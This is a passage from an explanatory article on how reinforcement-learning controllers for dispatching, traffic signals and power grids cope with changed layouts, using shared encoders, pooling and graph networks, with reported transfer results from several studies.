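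Hou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task and did not test whether a policy could adapt when its actions changed. If a tunnel opened, such a network would not need to be edited, but the tunnel's code would not indicate where the tunnel leads. The policy would have to produce that code by chance, which becomes less likely as training concentrates on the codes that already work.

### The same weights for three roads and four

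Changing observations raise a similar problem. An engineer can pad the input with spare slots, for example by building 30 slots into a dispatcher that currently reads 20 travel times. Each slot then needs a flag showing whether it is in use, because otherwise an empty slot looks like a road with a travel time of zero. The weights for a slot that stays empty during training also go untrained. Moving the roads between slots during training solves that, but the network then has to learn the same thing separately for each of the 30 slots.

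A shared encoder learns it once. This is a small network that processes the measurements from one road, and the program runs it separately for every road with the same weights. Suppose the encoder has just two weights and computes

−1 × minutes − 0.5 × vehicles queuing

| Road | Minutes | Vehicles queuing | Encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −12 |
| B | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| C | 12 | 10 | −17 |
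| Tunnel | 8 | 2 | −9 |

The dispatcher picks A from the first three roads. When the tunnel opens, the same two weights give the tunnel a score of −9, and the dispatcher picks it. Renumbering the roads doesn't change the choice, as long as each road keeps its own measurements.

Some decisions depend on all the roads together, such as whether to hold vans at the depot until traffic clears. For these, the program has to combine any number of encoder outputs into a summary of fixed size, which is called pooling. Adding the outputs gives −44 for three roads and −53 for four. A network trained on three roads would treat the lower total as worse traffic, even though the tunnel has improved conditions. By contrast, the average rises slightly, from −14.7 to −13.3, and the maximum rises from −12 to −9.

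Attention is a weighted average in which the network learns how much weight to give each road. If each weight is proportional to e^x, where x is the encoder's output, the summary rises from −12.2 to −9.2. The best choice depends on the decision. The maximum works well for sending out one van but not fifty, since one good road can't carry them all.

All of these methods run with four roads, but adding the outputs together would cause the network to make mistakes without producing an error message. The encoder can also misrepresent the tunnel. For example, if the tunnel bans vans carrying gas cylinders and neither of the encoder's inputs reflects the ban, the encoder will treat the tunnel as an ordinary road.

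### Graph networks

A shared encoder processes each road in isolation, but congestion spreads from one road to the next. A graph neural network adds the connections. It stores a vector h for each road and updates it using the vectors of adjoining roads, for example by

h′ = max(0, W h + U m)

where m is the average of the neighbours' vectors, W and U are grids of weights, and the maximum applies to each number separately. After two such updates, each road's vector contains information from roads two connections away. If each vector has 64 numbers, W and U are 64 × 64 grids whether the city has three roads or 3,000. To represent a closure, the program deletes the road and its connections.

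The output can also vary in size. In Braun's traffic-signal controller, a graph network scores every movement through a junction, such as turning left from the north. Each junction has its own table of ones and zeros showing which movements each phase allows, and a phase's score is the sum of its movements' scores. In his example, four movements score 1.2, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.4. A phase that allows the first two scores 1.9, and one that allows the other two scores 0.2, so the first phase is more likely to get the green light. A junction with six phases and 11 movements needs a larger table but no new weights.

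Adding the scores can favour phases simply because they contain more movements. For example, three movements scoring 0.7 each total 2.1, which beats two scoring 1.0 each. Braun acknowledges this bias but did not test a way to remove it.

### Results on new layouts

Braun's experiments show that a controller can run on a new layout without controlling it well. On a simulated 6 × 6 grid, larger than any in training, the controller served 4% to 14% more vehicles than max-pressure, depending on demand. When he removed the signals from half or three-quarters of the junctions, the controller still ran but performed less well relative to max-pressure. The input format was unchanged, but vehicles now arrived from junctions without signals, in patterns that were absent from training.

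He also trained one controller on simulations of four German cities and tested it in a fifth, Stuttgart, where it served 15% more vehicles than the best simple rule, a fixed-time plan. But in Mannheim, one of the four training cities, a rule based on queue lengths served 6% more vehicles than the learned controller. These results come from one training run. The learned controller could also change the lights every five seconds, while the simple rules could change them only every ten, so some of its advantage may come from more frequent switching rather than from learning.

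Sharing weights can also be a handicap on an irregular network, as MPLight's results in the Ingolstadt region suggested.

Policies seem to transfer better when they handle only a small part of the control task and a conventional algorithm does the rest. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the learned policy outputs only a coefficient for a max-pressure rule, which then chooses the signal phase. After training on roads in the Chinese city of Qinzhou, the policy controlled 28 simulated junctions in Lianyungang without further training. Average delay was only 2.4% higher than with a policy trained in Lianyungang.

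*SelectLight* (2026) follows a similar principle. A conventional planner generates several signal plans for the current traffic, and the learned policy selects one. A policy trained on the Lianyungang network and moved to Jiading scored 8% worse than one trained on Jiading, and the reverse move scored 3% worse. The next-best methods scored 16% and 29% worse. The planner generates its candidates from the new network's roads, so every plan the policy can select is made for that network.

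A power-grid controller's performance depends heavily on how the grid is represented as a graph. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) trained the same kind of reinforcement-learning controller with several graphs of one small grid. A compact graph of the substations worked better than more detailed ones, so including every physical connection does not always help.

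*Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) reports that graph networks trained on one power system did not generalise directly to another, because the typical inputs and outputs differed. It proposes keeping the middle of the network and retraining the encoders and the decoder on 10% of the new system's data.

*HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what carries over and what does not. Its controller decides when electric cars charge and must keep the voltage throughout a neighbourhood within limits. One shared policy controls every charger, and a graph network supplies it with information about the local grid. The deployed model has 383,702 learned weights whether there are 200 cars or 3,218. A single conventional network controlling all 3,218 cars would need about 65 million weights, and its size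 would change whenever the number of cars changed.

A controller trained on a network with eight transformers and 1,236 cars was moved to networks with 16 and 32 transformers without changing its learned weights. For each new network, the program rebuilt the list of electrical connections, the record of where each charger is, and a table of how each charger affects the voltage. On the 16-transformer network, 0.75% of voltage readings were outside the limits, compared with 0.94% for a controller trained there. On the 32-transformer network, the figures were 0.57% and 0.51%.

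The learned policy accounts for only part of this result. A safety filter checks and corrects its decisions, using a physical model of the new network to choose the direction of each correction. Without the filter, over 5% of readings were outside the limits on both networks. The transfer was also relatively easy, because the networks are nested parts of the same Australian system.

On a standard test network with a different layout and operating conditions, the filtered controller controlled voltages about as well as one trained on that network, but its reward was 34% worse (−393 per car compared with −294). Wang and colleagues caution that successfully loading the old weights is not enough evidence of transfer.

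Further training on the new layout may not improve every measure. After 25 training episodes on the network with 32 transformers, the controller's reward rose from −105 to −97 per car, but the share of voltage readings outside the limits more than tripled, from 0.57% to 2.04%.
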